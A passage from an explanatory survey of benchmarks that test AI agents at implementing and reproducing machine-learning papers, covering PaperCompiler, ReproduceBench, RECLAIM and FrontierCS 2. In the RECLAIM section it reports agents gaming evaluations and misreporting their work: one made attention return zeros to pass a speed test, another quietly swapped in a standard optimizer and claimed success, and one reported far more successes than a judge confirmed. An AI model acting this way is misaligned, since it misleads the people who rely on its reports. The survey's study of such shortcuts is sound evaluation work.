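PaperCoder's program had a basis generator and a layer that used its results, but the generator returned only one partition. In outline, the difference is this:

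```python
basis = [make_basis(p) for p in partitions]   # what the paper requires
basis = [make_basis(partitions[0])]           # what PaperCoder wrote
```

In the simple case, a layer that kept only the first function would return 1, 2 and 3, and each output would depend only on its own input. A layer that kept only the sum would return 6, 6 and 6. Both outputs have the right shape, and both layers would pass a test of equivariance, the property the architecture is designed to have, because reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

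Liu and colleagues write that such code "may appear structurally connected", but they don't report running it. The missing functions wouldn't cause a crash by themselves, since a program can sum a list of one function as easily as a list of 15. Comparing the program's output with that of the authors' code would expose the fault on almost any input. The judge gave PaperCoder's program 3.5 out of 5 when the judge had only the paper, and 2.9 when it also had the authors' code.

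### How PaperCompiler keeps the details

Liu and colleagues think details get lost because PaperCoder passes information between stages as free-form notes, which the model can shorten or reinterpret. Their scaffold, PaperCompiler, turns the paper into a list of explicit requirements before writing any code. Each entry records where the requirement comes from, what the code must do, which simplifications are not allowed, and whether the paper states the detail or the model inferred it. PaperCompiler then assigns each core requirement to one file and includes it in the instructions for writing that file.

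For Universal Neural Functionals, the instructions required the model to keep the link between every valid partition and its basis function. The new program listed all the partitions and scored 4.9 in the comparison with the authors' code, up from 2.9.

Liu and colleagues also ran both scaffolds on all 90 Paper2Code papers, with o3-mini writing the code and the same judge grading it. The average score rose from 3.65 to 4.15 when the judge was given the authors' code as a reference, and from 4.56 to 4.78 when it wasn't. The share of criticisms that the judge rated highly severe fell from 13.2% to 6.1%.

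The improvement was smaller for the kind of fault PaperCompiler is meant to prevent. Criticisms about a weakened or simplified algorithm fell only from 28.0% to 24.6% of the total. Mismatches between the interfaces or data formats of different parts of the code, which running it could reveal, rose from 2.3% to 4.0%. PaperCompiler also uses about 1.7 times as many tokens. On one reinforcement-learning paper, it did worse than PaperCoder because its program fell back on dummy data and omitted a required mode.

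Liu and colleagues then used nine papers to test which parts of PaperCompiler mattered. Removing the part that gives each file only its relevant requirements raised the average score from 4.57 to 4.72 when the judge had only the paper, but lowered it from 4.38 to 4.11 when the judge also had the authors' code. One of the resulting programs returned a fixed response where it should have used a model to analyse images and text. The judge still gave that program 3.75 out of 5 when it had the authors' code for comparison.

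## Judging implementations by their results in ReproduceBench and RECLAIM

Once the generated code runs, evaluators can also use it to repeat the paper's experiment and compare the result, such as an accuracy, with the one the authors obtained. MLAlgo-Bench does this for single modules. ReproduceBench and RECLAIM do it for an experiment from a paper, so the score also depends on data handling, training settings and evaluation code. A correctly implemented network can therefore score poorly because of a bad learning rate.

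### The performance gap

*AUTOREPRODUCE* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a scaffold of the same name and ReproduceBench, a benchmark of 13 papers from 2021 to 2023. Each paper addresses a different problem, such as traffic forecasting or removing haze from photographs, and most propose a new architecture. The team cut each official repository down to its core and reran it to get a reference result. The agent receives the paper, the name of one experiment and, for unusual datasets, the code that prepares the data.

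The performance gap measures how far the agent's results are from the reference results:

gap = (1/n) Σ |P_ref − P_agent| / max(P_ref, P_agent)

where n is the number of experiments. If the code doesn't run, P_agent is 0 and the gap for that experiment is 1, the maximum. The table works through three of the papers with their real reference values and invented results for the agent.

| Paper | Measure | Reference | Agent | Gap |
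|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | Mean squared error | 0.4008 | 0.5010 | 0.20 |
| TDGNN-w | Accuracy | 0.7651 | 0.7268 | 0.05 |
| SFNet | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | 39.68 | 0 (crashed) | 1.00 |

The average gap is 42%, mostly because one program crashed. The average for the two programs that ran is 12.5%.

The formula does not distinguish between results that are better and worse than the paper's. An iTransformer with an error of 0.3206, a fifth below the reference, also has a gap of 0.20. That makes sense in a test of reproduction, because a much better result, like a much worse one, suggests that the agent's program differs from the original.

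The size of the gap depends more than it should on the choice of measure. If SFNet's output were 4 decibels below the reference, the gap would be 10%. But decibels are logarithmic, so the squared error would be about 2.5 times as large, and the same images scored on squared error would have a gap of 60%.

### Five measures of the same code

ReproduceBench reports the performance gap, the execution rate and three scores from an LLM judge, OpenAI's o1. For the paper-level score, o1 picks five key points from the paper and checks the generated code for each. For the code-level score, it compares the generated code with the reference implementation. The mixed-level score uses both the key points and the reference code.

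Zhao and colleagues ran every system three times on each paper. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the average gap among the programs that ran without crashing.

| Scaffold and model | Paper-level | Code-level | Mixed-level | Execution rate | Gap | Gap when code ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 57.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 85% |
| Agent Laboratory, GPT-4o | 63.5 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 23.1% | 82.3% | 23% |
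| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 90.4 | 47.5 | 60.3 | 17.9% | 89.2% | 40% |
| AutoReproduce, GPT-4o | 82.1 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 76.9% | 41.8% | 24% |
| AutoReproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 54.1 | 70.0 | 84.6% | 31.6% | 19% |
| AutoReproduce, o3-mini | 90.9 | 58.5 | 75.2 | 92.3% | 24.3% | 18% |
| AutoReproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6 | 60.3 | 77.6 | 94.9% | 19.7% | 15% |

With o3-mini, PaperCoder and AutoReproduce have almost the same paper-level score, but their gaps are 89% and 24%. The main reason is that AutoReproduce runs its code on small batches of data and fixes the errors, while PaperCoder never runs its code. Only seven of PaperCoder's 39 programs worked. Seo and colleagues found that small repairs can be enough to get such code working, so a gap of 89% doesn't mean the networks were 89% wrong. Students who graded the code by hand gave PaperCoder 6.8 out of 10 for the method and AutoReproduce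 7.4.

An experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports the same conclusion. Removing debugging and refinement from AutoReproduce lowered the mixed-level score by less than two points but increased the gap from 32% to 89%.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the models reproduced the overall architecture well but often got details wrong, such as a convolution's stride (how far the filter moves at each step) and padding (the border added around the image). Wrong tensor shapes inside the network caused most of the crashes. The models even made mistakes with well-known pre-trained networks, such as getting the width of hidden layers wrong.

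The human grades also help rank the judge's three scores. For each system, the paper-level score correlated with the human grades at between 0.37 and 0.52, and the mixed-level score at between 0.78 and 0.83. PaperCoder's near-perfect reference-free scores had suggested that a judge given only the paper misses a lot, and these correlations support that.

### Borrowing from the papers a paper cites

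AutoReproduce tries to recover unstated details through what Zhao and colleagues call paper lineage. One agent picks three closely related papers from the reference list, giving priority to those whose methods are baselines in the main experiment. It downloads the papers, summarises them and looks for their repositories. A second agent selects the useful files. Each summary and its code become an example that the model consults while writing the new program. If a forecasting paper doesn't explain how to rescale its data, the code of an earlier forecasting paper may show the usual way.

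Without this step, AutoReproduce's gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 31.6% to 39.6%. This increase is weak evidence on its own, because the comparison covered only 13 papers with one run each, so a single extra crash can add up to 7.7 points. The benefit is more believable because the mixed-level score also fell, from 70.0 to 63.2, as did o3-mini's score on PaperBench's Code-Dev, from 48.5% to 44.1%.

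An agent that searches related repositories could find the code it is supposed to write, because research groups sometimes add their newer models to an older repository.

### Three kinds of unstated knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, take the idea further with a system called PaperRepro. They borrow a classification of tacit knowledge from Harry Collins, who studies how scientists reproduce each other's work, and define each kind by what an agent needs in order to recover it:

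- Relational knowledge becomes available once the agent sees the code of cited papers. It includes which components the authors reused and how they changed them.
- Somatic knowledge comes from running the program and watching what happens, as when a programmer notices that a calculation is numerically unstable.
- Collective knowledge consists of a field's habits, such as typical hyperparameter ranges, which emerge only from many implementations.

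For the first kind, PaperRepro has several language models rank the cited papers by relevance, then sorts the new method's components into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write. For example, PGL, a recommendation system from one target paper, needs a graph that connects similar items. PaperRepro found two candidates in earlier work, one with a fixed graph and one whose graph changes during training. It chose the fixed graph, as the official PGL code does.

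For the second kind, the system repeatedly runs the program, compares the results with the published ones and edits the code. For the third, it practises on 191 other papers. It groups papers with similar implementations, tries to reproduce them, and keeps the practices that recur in at least half of a group and improve results on a separate set of papers.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommendation, time series and graph learning, with two datasets per paper. They say these papers were released "after 2025", but since the study is from March 2026, they may mean from January 2025 onwards. If so, some of the papers could have been in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind every system in the comparison.

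PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce, 57.9% for PaperCoder and 66.0% for the general coding scaffold OpenHands. The paper reports the improvement over AutoReproduce as 24.68%, which is the difference in percentage points; the relative reduction is 71%. PaperRepro's gap varied by task, from 3.3% in long-term forecasting to 25.4% in time-series anomaly detection.

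| What the team removed | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Component-by-component reuse of cited code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Lessons from groups of papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of the most relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Running and repairing the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running and repairing the code helped most, but it also makes the low gap harder to interpret. The loop ends when the program's results are close enough to the official ones or when the attempts run out, and the benchmark then scores the program on much the same difference. Using the published numbers is legitimate, and a person reproducing a paper would do it too. But an agent can reduce the gap by adjusting a hyperparameter to compensate for a fault in the network, without fixing the fault.

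The human grades suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Experts gave PaperRepro's code 8.5 out of 10 for the method and AutoReproduce's code 6.2. But much of the code was reused. In the first drafts for time-series papers, half the code came unchanged from related implementations and another 28% was adapted from them. Researchers often work this way, but the reuse makes the result weaker evidence that a model can build an unfamiliar architecture from text alone.

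The 66% gap for OpenHands is surprising with a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues don't report execution rates in their main results, so one can't tell whether the programs crashed or ran but performed badly.

### One published result per paper in RECLAIM

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and one result to reproduce from each. Each result comes from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-and-text model to a new task, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs.

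The agents see the target value but have to work out the settings from the paper. For 62 papers, their result must fall within the authors' stated tolerance or, if there is none, within 5% of the target. For SharpZO, the 5% margin covers results from about 75.4% to 83.4%. For another 35 papers, the result only has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

How much code an agent has to write depends on what the authors released. The agent has to implement the whole method only for papers without code, and that method may be a training procedure or an attack rather than an architecture. The table shows how many targets each agent reproduced, with one attempt per paper.

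| Agent | Code and trained weights released (34 papers) | Code but no weights (33) | No code (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Muse Spark is a commercial model from Meta, and the other three are open-weight. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best systems of late 2026 might do much better than the four tested.

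Missing code probably explains only part of the drop to 10%. The papers without code also need far more computing, and agents did worse in general on papers that need more. Eight of the 33 papers without code fall in the group that needs the most computing, compared with none of the 34 papers that released everything.

The most common mistake, made in 38 of the 132 attempts without released code, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper. On a paper about recognising rare categories of images, MiniMax's version of the baseline reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with the published 61.4%. That gap should have been a warning that something basic was wrong, but the agent carried on, and its version of the new method reached 40.8% instead of the published 65.9%.

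### Random seeds and computing budgets

In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they can't separate the agents' errors from variation between seeds and machines.

Variation between seeds can make a correct implementation miss the published result. Suppose a correct implementation averages 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds, and the published figure is also 80%. A 5% tolerance allows 76% to 84%, and a single run would fall outside that range about 18% of the time. If the published figure were a lucky 83%, the chance of missing would rise to 36%. Averaging five runs would reduce it to 20%, and averaging 20 would reduce it to about 4%.

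More runs take more computing time, which is limited. RECLAIM allows agents up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The agents used only 18.5% of their allowance overall, and Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing power wasn't the limiting factor. It can still affect the verdict on an implementation, because agents restrict their own use of it. While reproducing Default MoE, DeepSeek stopped training the baseline after 205 steps because of a time limit it had set itself, with more than half its allowance unused. The baseline was undertrained, so comparing the new architecture with it was of little use, however well the agent had built the network.

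The cap also favours small experiments, where a new component may make little difference to the result.

### Right network, wrong number, and the reverse

MiniMax faithfully implemented SemCoT, a method that replaces a language model's written reasoning with hidden tokens, but did not reproduce the paper's result. The paper's code had been released without trained weights. MiniMax trained the network with that code and got 39% of a set of maths questions right, compared with about 46% in the paper. The released test set had 200 questions, not the 300 described in the paper, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. MiniMax considered but did not start a further run that would have taken about two hours, although it had 31 hours left.

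The opposite error is easy to make with LayerNorm Scaling, a small change to the Transformer that shrinks the output of each normalisation layer according to its depth in the network. DeepSeek discovered that the authors' released program never applied it. In simplified form, the fault was this:

```python
norm_type = os.getenv('NORM_TYPE').lower()   # 'LNS' becomes 'lns'
if norm_type == 'LNS':                       # never true
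    apply_layernorm_scaling()
```

DeepSeek fixed the comparison and checked that the network's outputs changed. It then trained the network with and without the scaling, and got perplexities of 24.93 and 25.07 against a target of 25.76. Both are within 5% of the target, so an ordinary Transformer that left out the paper's whole contribution would have passed if judged by perplexity alone. The paper's own baseline, at 26.73, would also have passed.

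Comparing the improvement over the baseline would be a more sensitive test, but also a noisier one. The scaling lowered perplexity by 0.97 in the paper and by only 0.14 in DeepSeek's runs, which used one seed each.

A wide tolerance is especially lenient when scores are high. For one paper without code, the target is 97.3% accuracy. With a 5% tolerance, a network with 92.5% accuracy would pass despite making nearly three times as many errors as the original.

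Some agents deliberately took shortcuts. One paper speeds up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers with a simpler linear calculation, and the target is the speedup. When a faithful version was too slow, MiniMax made the attention return zeros. This takes less computation than the linear calculation, and a speed test doesn't check whether the model still writes sensible text. Muse Spark tried another paper's new optimizer, got stuck near 12% accuracy and switched to a standard one. It then reported success with 89.3% against a target of 79.0%, although the standard optimizer is the kind of method the paper argues against.

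RECLAIM caught both because it checks more than the number. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the code and logs, traces the result to the run that produced it, and scores the attempt from 0 to 10. An attempt needs at least 8 to count as a reproduction, and both of these got 0. The judge agreed fairly well with human graders on which attempts had succeeded (F1 of 0.82). The agents' own reports were less reliable. MiniMax reported 43 successes, but the judge counted only 10 of its attempts as reproductions. DeepSeek reported 19, and the judge counted 27.

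PaperBenchX, which the Chinese company UniPat AI released in October 2026, has stricter requirements for evidence. It deletes every output the agent submits, disconnects the network and reruns the whole workflow. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten configurations tested, completed 13 of the 93 replication tasks, or 13.98%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's article *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). The tasks come from 12 research areas, including electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics, and many require specialist simulation software. An agent can fail one by choosing the wrong boundary conditions for an electromagnetic field, so the low completion rate is weak evidence of whether it could build a neural network.

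## Replacing a paper's contribution in FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deleted the main contribution from the code released with published computer-science papers and had agents write a replacement. The replacement has to beat the original, for example by running faster at the same quality. SciReplicate-Bench and similar benchmarks also remove code, but they require the new version to match the original.

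The team, led by researchers at UC Berkeley, built 47 of its 48 tasks this way, and the other is an original code-breaking challenge. The tasks come from 13 domains, including databases, cryptography and robotics, so most don't involve neural networks.

### Does the agent see the paper?

The agent gets the authors' repository with the code for the paper's contribution deleted. The remaining program still declares and calls the missing functions, so the agent can see their names and how the rest of the code uses them. It may edit only the files that held the deleted code.

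The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions as it works, and an automated judge returns a score on a set of development tests and the number of tests that met each requirement. The agent then picks one version as final. The judge runs it on hidden tests with new inputs or random seeds, and the agent passes only if its code meets the threshold for every metric on every test.

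Mang and colleagues give the agent the repository, while the judge keeps the evaluation program, the hidden tests and the paper authors' deleted code. They don't mention giving the agent the paper, and it can't look the paper up online. FrontierCS 2 therefore seems to test whether an agent can devise a good method rather than implement one that a paper describes.

As in SciReplicate-Bench, the agent may still be able to infer part of the idea from the surrounding code, and the model may have memorized the paper during training.

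### Nine machine-learning tasks

Nine of the 48 tasks are in machine learning. Judging by the titles of the source papers, most concern parts of training, such as loss functions or the arithmetic inside an optimizer. The clearest case of a change to a network's structure comes from *Transformers without Normalization* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025).

Zhu and colleagues replace the Transformer's normalisation step with a layer called Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

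DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the network learns α, β and γ. Suppose a word is represented by the numbers 0, 2 and 4. Normalisation turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while DyT with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0 turns them into 0, 0.76 and 0.96. Changing the last number from 4 to 10 changes all three outputs of normalisation, because the mean and spread change, but only the last output of DyT.

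A test of faithful implementation would require this formula. In FrontierCS 2, an agent could use a different function and pass if the resulting network did well enough. It has little room to search for one, since it gets half an hour on a graphics processor for its own experiments and can have only three versions scored. The final evaluation, including any training, is limited to 15 minutes. Mang and colleagues don't report how the agents did on this task.

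### A faster attention layer for video

They do describe the results for SVG-EAR, an attention method that Zhou, Mang and colleagues published in 2026. The benchmark lists SVG-EAR in a separate six-task domain, machine-learning systems, but the method changes what an attention layer computes.

SVG-EAR speeds up video diffusion models, which generate a video by removing noise in many steps and spend most of their time on attention. The method sorts queries and keys into clusters and estimates attention for some pairs of clusters from the clusters' averages. Time for exact computation is limited, so the method uses it on the pairs whose estimates would be furthest off.

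For example, suppose a query attends to four elements in two clusters. The scores are 2.2 and 2.2 in cluster A, and 0 and 2.2 in cluster B. The softmax uses their exponentials, which are about 9, 9, 1 and 9.

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | 9, 9 | 1, 9 |
| Values | 2, 4 | 0, 10 |
| Exact total weight | 18 | 10 |
| Exact weighted sum | 54 | 90 |
| Estimated total weight | 18 | 6 |
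| Estimated weighted sum | 54 | 30 |

The estimate treats every element in a cluster as having the cluster's average score and value. In cluster B, the average score is 1.1, whose exponential is about 3, so the two elements get a total weight of 6. Their average value is 5, which gives a weighted sum of 30.

The correct output is (54 + 90) / (18 + 10), or about 5.14. If there is time to compute only one cluster exactly, it should be B, even though A has more weight. The estimate for A is already right, so computing B exactly and estimating A gives 5.14. Computing A exactly and estimating B would give (54 + 30) / (18 + 6), or 3.5.

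Mang and colleagues deleted the attention class and the three routines that average the clusters, choose the pairs and combine exact results with estimates. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the time the authors' version takes and stay close to it on three measures of image quality. One of these, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, may differ by only 0.25 decibels. A drop of that size means the squared error is about 6% larger.

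An agent that restored the authors' code exactly would match its image quality but take 100% of its time, so it would fail.

No agent passed. Most were faster than the authors' code on every video, but none met all the image requirements. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model from OpenAI, came closest. It kept the authors' design but measured the error of the estimates instead of predicting it. Every few steps, its code computes exact attention for a few queries and checks how well different amounts of exact calculation reproduce the result. Each attention head then uses the least exact calculation that keeps the error below a limit.

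Astra also corrected a bias that the original paper had left in its estimates. In the example, such a bias gives cluster B a weight of 6 instead of 10, because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. On average, Astra's videos were closer to the full-attention videos than the original paper's were, and its code was faster on every video. Astra failed because of the image quality in two of its videos.

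Someone reading Astra's code would probably conclude that Astra could implement SVG-EAR, but the official result is a failure.

### Passes, scores and costs

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's leaderboard of 20 models in early December. The last column gives a separate score for code quality, which Faisal reports for three of the models.

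| Model | Developer | Tasks passed (of 48) | Pass rate | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 28 | 58% | 51.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 26 | 54% | 51.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 26 | 54% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 24 | 50% | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 22 | 46% | not given |
| Each of the other 15 | Various | 11 or fewer | 23% or less | not given |

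The ranking at the top is not very reliable. With 48 tasks and one run at each, luck could easily change a model's total by two or three. According to Faisal, the benchmark's authors consider the differences between the three continuous scores within statistical noise.

Mang and colleagues' own evaluation covered 12 models. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed 58% of the tasks there, including 28 of the 32 that at least one agent passed. No agent passed the other 16.

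Gemini 4 Argon's 26 passes are inconsistent with that evaluation, in which every model except Claude Opus 5.5 passed fewer than half of the tasks, or at most 23. Gemini's provider refused two of its runs, which counted as failures, but even if both had passed, its total would have been at most 25. Someone may have rerun the model before December.

Neither source gives pass counts by domain. All 28 of Claude's passes could have come from the 39 tasks outside machine learning, so its total is weak evidence about its skill with neural networks.

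A high continuous score doesn't guarantee a pass. One of the machine-learning tasks, KV Compaction, involves shrinking the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier text. The model then answers questions about 24 articles. Leaving aside a penalty for storing more than the authors' method does, the score for an article in one version of the task is

accuracy × (0.75 + 0.25e), where e = 0.5 + log₁₀(r) / 6

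and r is the speed relative to the authors' code. The value of e can't go below 0 or above 1. Code that runs at the authors' speed and gets 80% of the questions right scores 70.0 out of 100. Code that is ten times as fast but gets only 77% right scores 70.6. The faster code has the higher score, but it would fail if the accuracy threshold were 78%.

Something like this seems to have happened to Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal mentions a task on which the model had the best overall score but failed on two of 24 articles. Faisal calls this a database task, but the 24 articles match KV Compaction.

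The top models cost roughly $17 to $40 per task. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the whole benchmark costs about $1,000 in model fees and $400 in computing, or about $29 per task. Mang and colleagues estimated how the models would compare if each run had a spending limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the lowest limits and Claude Opus 5.5 at the highest. DeepSeek's lead depends on how one prices its tokens, because its recorded costs are lower bounds.

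The top five models on the leaderboard are all commercial, so no open-weight model passed more than 11 tasks. Mang and colleagues also fitted a capability index, which uses each metric a model beat and how close its failed attempts came. Commercial models took the first four places on this index. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came fifth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash seventh and Kimi K3 eighth, although the uncertainty is too large to separate models with similar scores. GLM 5.3 may not have been open-weight at the time because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights over cybersecurity risks.

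### Better than the authors or the same as the authors

One advantage of judging code by whether it improves on the original is that an agent can pass with a method the authors didn't think of. This happened in a cryptography task called QuarterPIR. The original program lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. Each reply includes many values, but the user needs only one. Muse Wonder 1.0, a model from Meta, replaced these values with two checksums from which the user can work out the one they need. This made lookups 27% smaller, according to Faisal. A test that compared each reply with the original program's would have rejected the improvement.

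Contamination is also less of a problem, because a model that had memorized all of the authors' code would still have to improve it. Memorization could still help, because the model could spend its five hours improving the original and might also have memorized a later paper that had already improved it.

Rerunning the authors' code also makes the comparison fairer. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark limited to machine learning, withholds a paper's method from its repository but compares the agent's results with published ones. That can be misleading when hardware affects the result. Suppose a paper reports 10 seconds on an old processor, and its code would take 5 seconds on a new one. An agent whose code takes 8 seconds on the new processor beats the published figure, although its method is slower than the paper's. In FrontierCS 2, the judge measures both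 programs itself.

The main disadvantage is that a pass doesn't show that the agent built what the paper describes. The new code may lack something the original could do. In the BBQ task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which packet a network device should send next. Claude Opus 5.5 passed with the fastest circuit, but its design can't handle priority queues as large as those the original was meant for. The hidden tests didn't go up to that size. Similarly, a new attention layer could be faster on the test videos but not work on longer ones.

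Failures are also hard to interpret because an agent fails a task like SVG-EAR whether it restores the original perfectly or submits nothing. Mang and colleagues leave the original authors' code off their capability index because it "cannot beat itself".

FrontierCS 2 could show more about implementation from its existing results by counting the runs that came within a few percent of the original paper's code on every metric. But the agents in those runs didn't have the paper. Running the same tasks with and without the paper in the repository would show how much the agents gain from reading a description of the method.

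## How open-weight and commercial models compare

On FrontierCS 2, no open-weight model passed more than 11 of the 48 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28. The gap was much smaller on other benchmarks. The table gives the best open-weight and the best commercial score on each benchmark that tested both. The ratio is the open-weight score divided by the commercial score, so 1 means the two scores were equal.

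| Benchmark | Models from | Best open-weight | Best commercial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD²Bench (before Llama-3) | 2023 | Llama-2-70b, 0.12 | GPT-4-32k, 0.65 | 0.18 |
| RD²Bench | 2023–24 | Llama-3-70b, 0.60 | GPT-4-32k, 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MLAlgo-Bench | 2024 | Qwen-2.5-72B, 34.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48.8% | 0.71 |
| PaperBench, code requirements | 2024–25 | DeepSeek-R1, 9.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35.4% | 0.28 |
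| SciReplicate-Bench | 2024–25 | DeepSeek-V3, 22% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 39% | 0.56 |
| RECODE-H, no hints | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1, 10.8% | GPT-5, 29.4% | 0.37 |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | 2025–26 | Kimi K2.5, 63.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 72.9% | 0.87 |
| SA-Bench | 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.282 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.301 | 0.94 |
| RECLAIM | 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 27% | Muse Spark 1.2, 23% | 1.17 |
| FrontierCS 2 | 2026 | 23% at most | Claude Opus 5.5, 58% | 0.39 at most |

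The RD²Bench figures are value scores averaged over the six designs. The first PaperBench row gives results with the basic scaffold, the only one Starace and colleagues used with DeepSeek-R1.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Open-weight models have improved a lot since Llama-2, but most of the increase in the ratio of open-weight to commercial performance came with Llama-3, Meta's next generation. The ratio was much lower on several tests of 2025 models, and in 2026 it ranged from under 0.4 to above 1. The table shows no clear overall trend.

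PaperBench gives the fairest comparison over time, because its 20 papers and their code requirements stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1's score was 28% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. About a year later, DeepSeek-V3.2's score was 65% of Claude Opus 4.5's, and Kimi K2.5's was 87%. Some of this large gain may come from persistence, since R1 often stopped before it had finished.

The two highest ratios for 2026 probably make open-weight models look better than they are. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. SA-Bench used GPT-5.5 only as the judge, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro wasn't compared with it. FrontierCS 2 included some of the strongest commercial models of late 2026, but most of its tasks don't involve neural networks, and the agents apparently didn't have the papers.

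### Does the gap widen on harder tasks?

How Llama models compare with GPT-4-turbo on RD²Bench depends on the version. Llama-2's average value score was 38% of GPT-4-turbo's on the easy designs and zero on all the others. Llama-3's was 76% of GPT-4-turbo's on the easy designs and slightly higher than GPT-4-turbo's on the medium ones.

RECODE-H has more tasks and shows a clearer pattern. When the feedback included the reference code, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 99% as many tasks as GPT-5. That figure fell to 77% with written instructions for fixing the error, 59% with a short description of the error, and 37% with no hints. GPT-5's lead was 18.6 percentage points in both of the last two conditions, so the gap between the models widened there only in relative terms.

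A constant lag between two models can produce a falling ratio like this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of software task that each kind of model can complete half the time, and estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If a closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, an open-weight model does so with tasks of about 6.9 hours. Suppose also that each model is equally likely to fail at every point of a task, as in Ord's half-life model. Their success rates then drift apart as tasks get longer:

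| Length of task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 24 hours | 25% | 9% | 0.36 |

The gap between the same two models looks much larger on long tasks than on short ones, where they seem nearly level. Implementing a paper may not follow this formula, but the calculation is a reason to be careful when comparing ratios from benchmarks that require very different amounts of work.

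### What else affects the ratios

How two models compare can depend on the scaffold. In SA-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score was 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's in the basic scaffold, 102% in OpenHands and 80% in PaperCoder. Scaffolds that do the planning help weak models most, so they tend to narrow the gap with strong ones. For example, GPT-4o reached 30% of Claude's score in the basic scaffold and 66% in PaperCoder.

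The models' age and size also affect the comparison. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April 2026, whereas two of the three commercial models it was compared with in SA-Bench dated from 2024 and 2025. Many open-weight models are also small enough to run on modest hardware. Qwen3.6-27B reproduced 13 of RECLAIM's 100 results, but this is little evidence of what the largest open-weight models can do. Comparing models of similar size would be fairer in some ways, but companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models.

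Contamination could favour either side, since models with later training cut-offs are more likely to have seen a paper's code. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares eight benchmarks with private data and nine with public data. Open-weight models were roughly 8–10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on the public ones. Perhaps their developers trained on public test questions or tuned their models for them, but the private benchmarks may instead test different skills. If contamination is the reason, the ratios in the table are probably too high, because most of the table's benchmarks use papers whose code is public.

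The Code-Dev scores for Kimi K2.5 and its commercial rivals all come from Moonshot, Kimi's developer. A developer can unintentionally favour its own model, and Starace and colleagues suspected they had favoured OpenAI's models in this way.

### Code that crashes and code that departs from the paper

Weak and strong models tend to fail in different ways. Chen and colleagues report execution rates for RD²Bench, which can be used to count crashes. Each model made 80 attempts at the four medium and hard designs.

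| Model | Crashed | Ran |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b (open-weight) | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-4-32k | 24 | 56 |
| Llama-3-70b (open-weight) | 23 | 57 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20 | 60 |

None of the programs that ran matched the reference shapes fully. All of Llama-2's failures were crashes, while three quarters of GPT-4-turbo's were programs that ran but returned something different from the reference. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as an extra axis of length 1. The type of failure varies with the model's capability rather than with whether its weights are public. Llama-3's results are similar to GPT-4's, and the commercial GPT-3.5 crashed more than twice as often as Llama-3.

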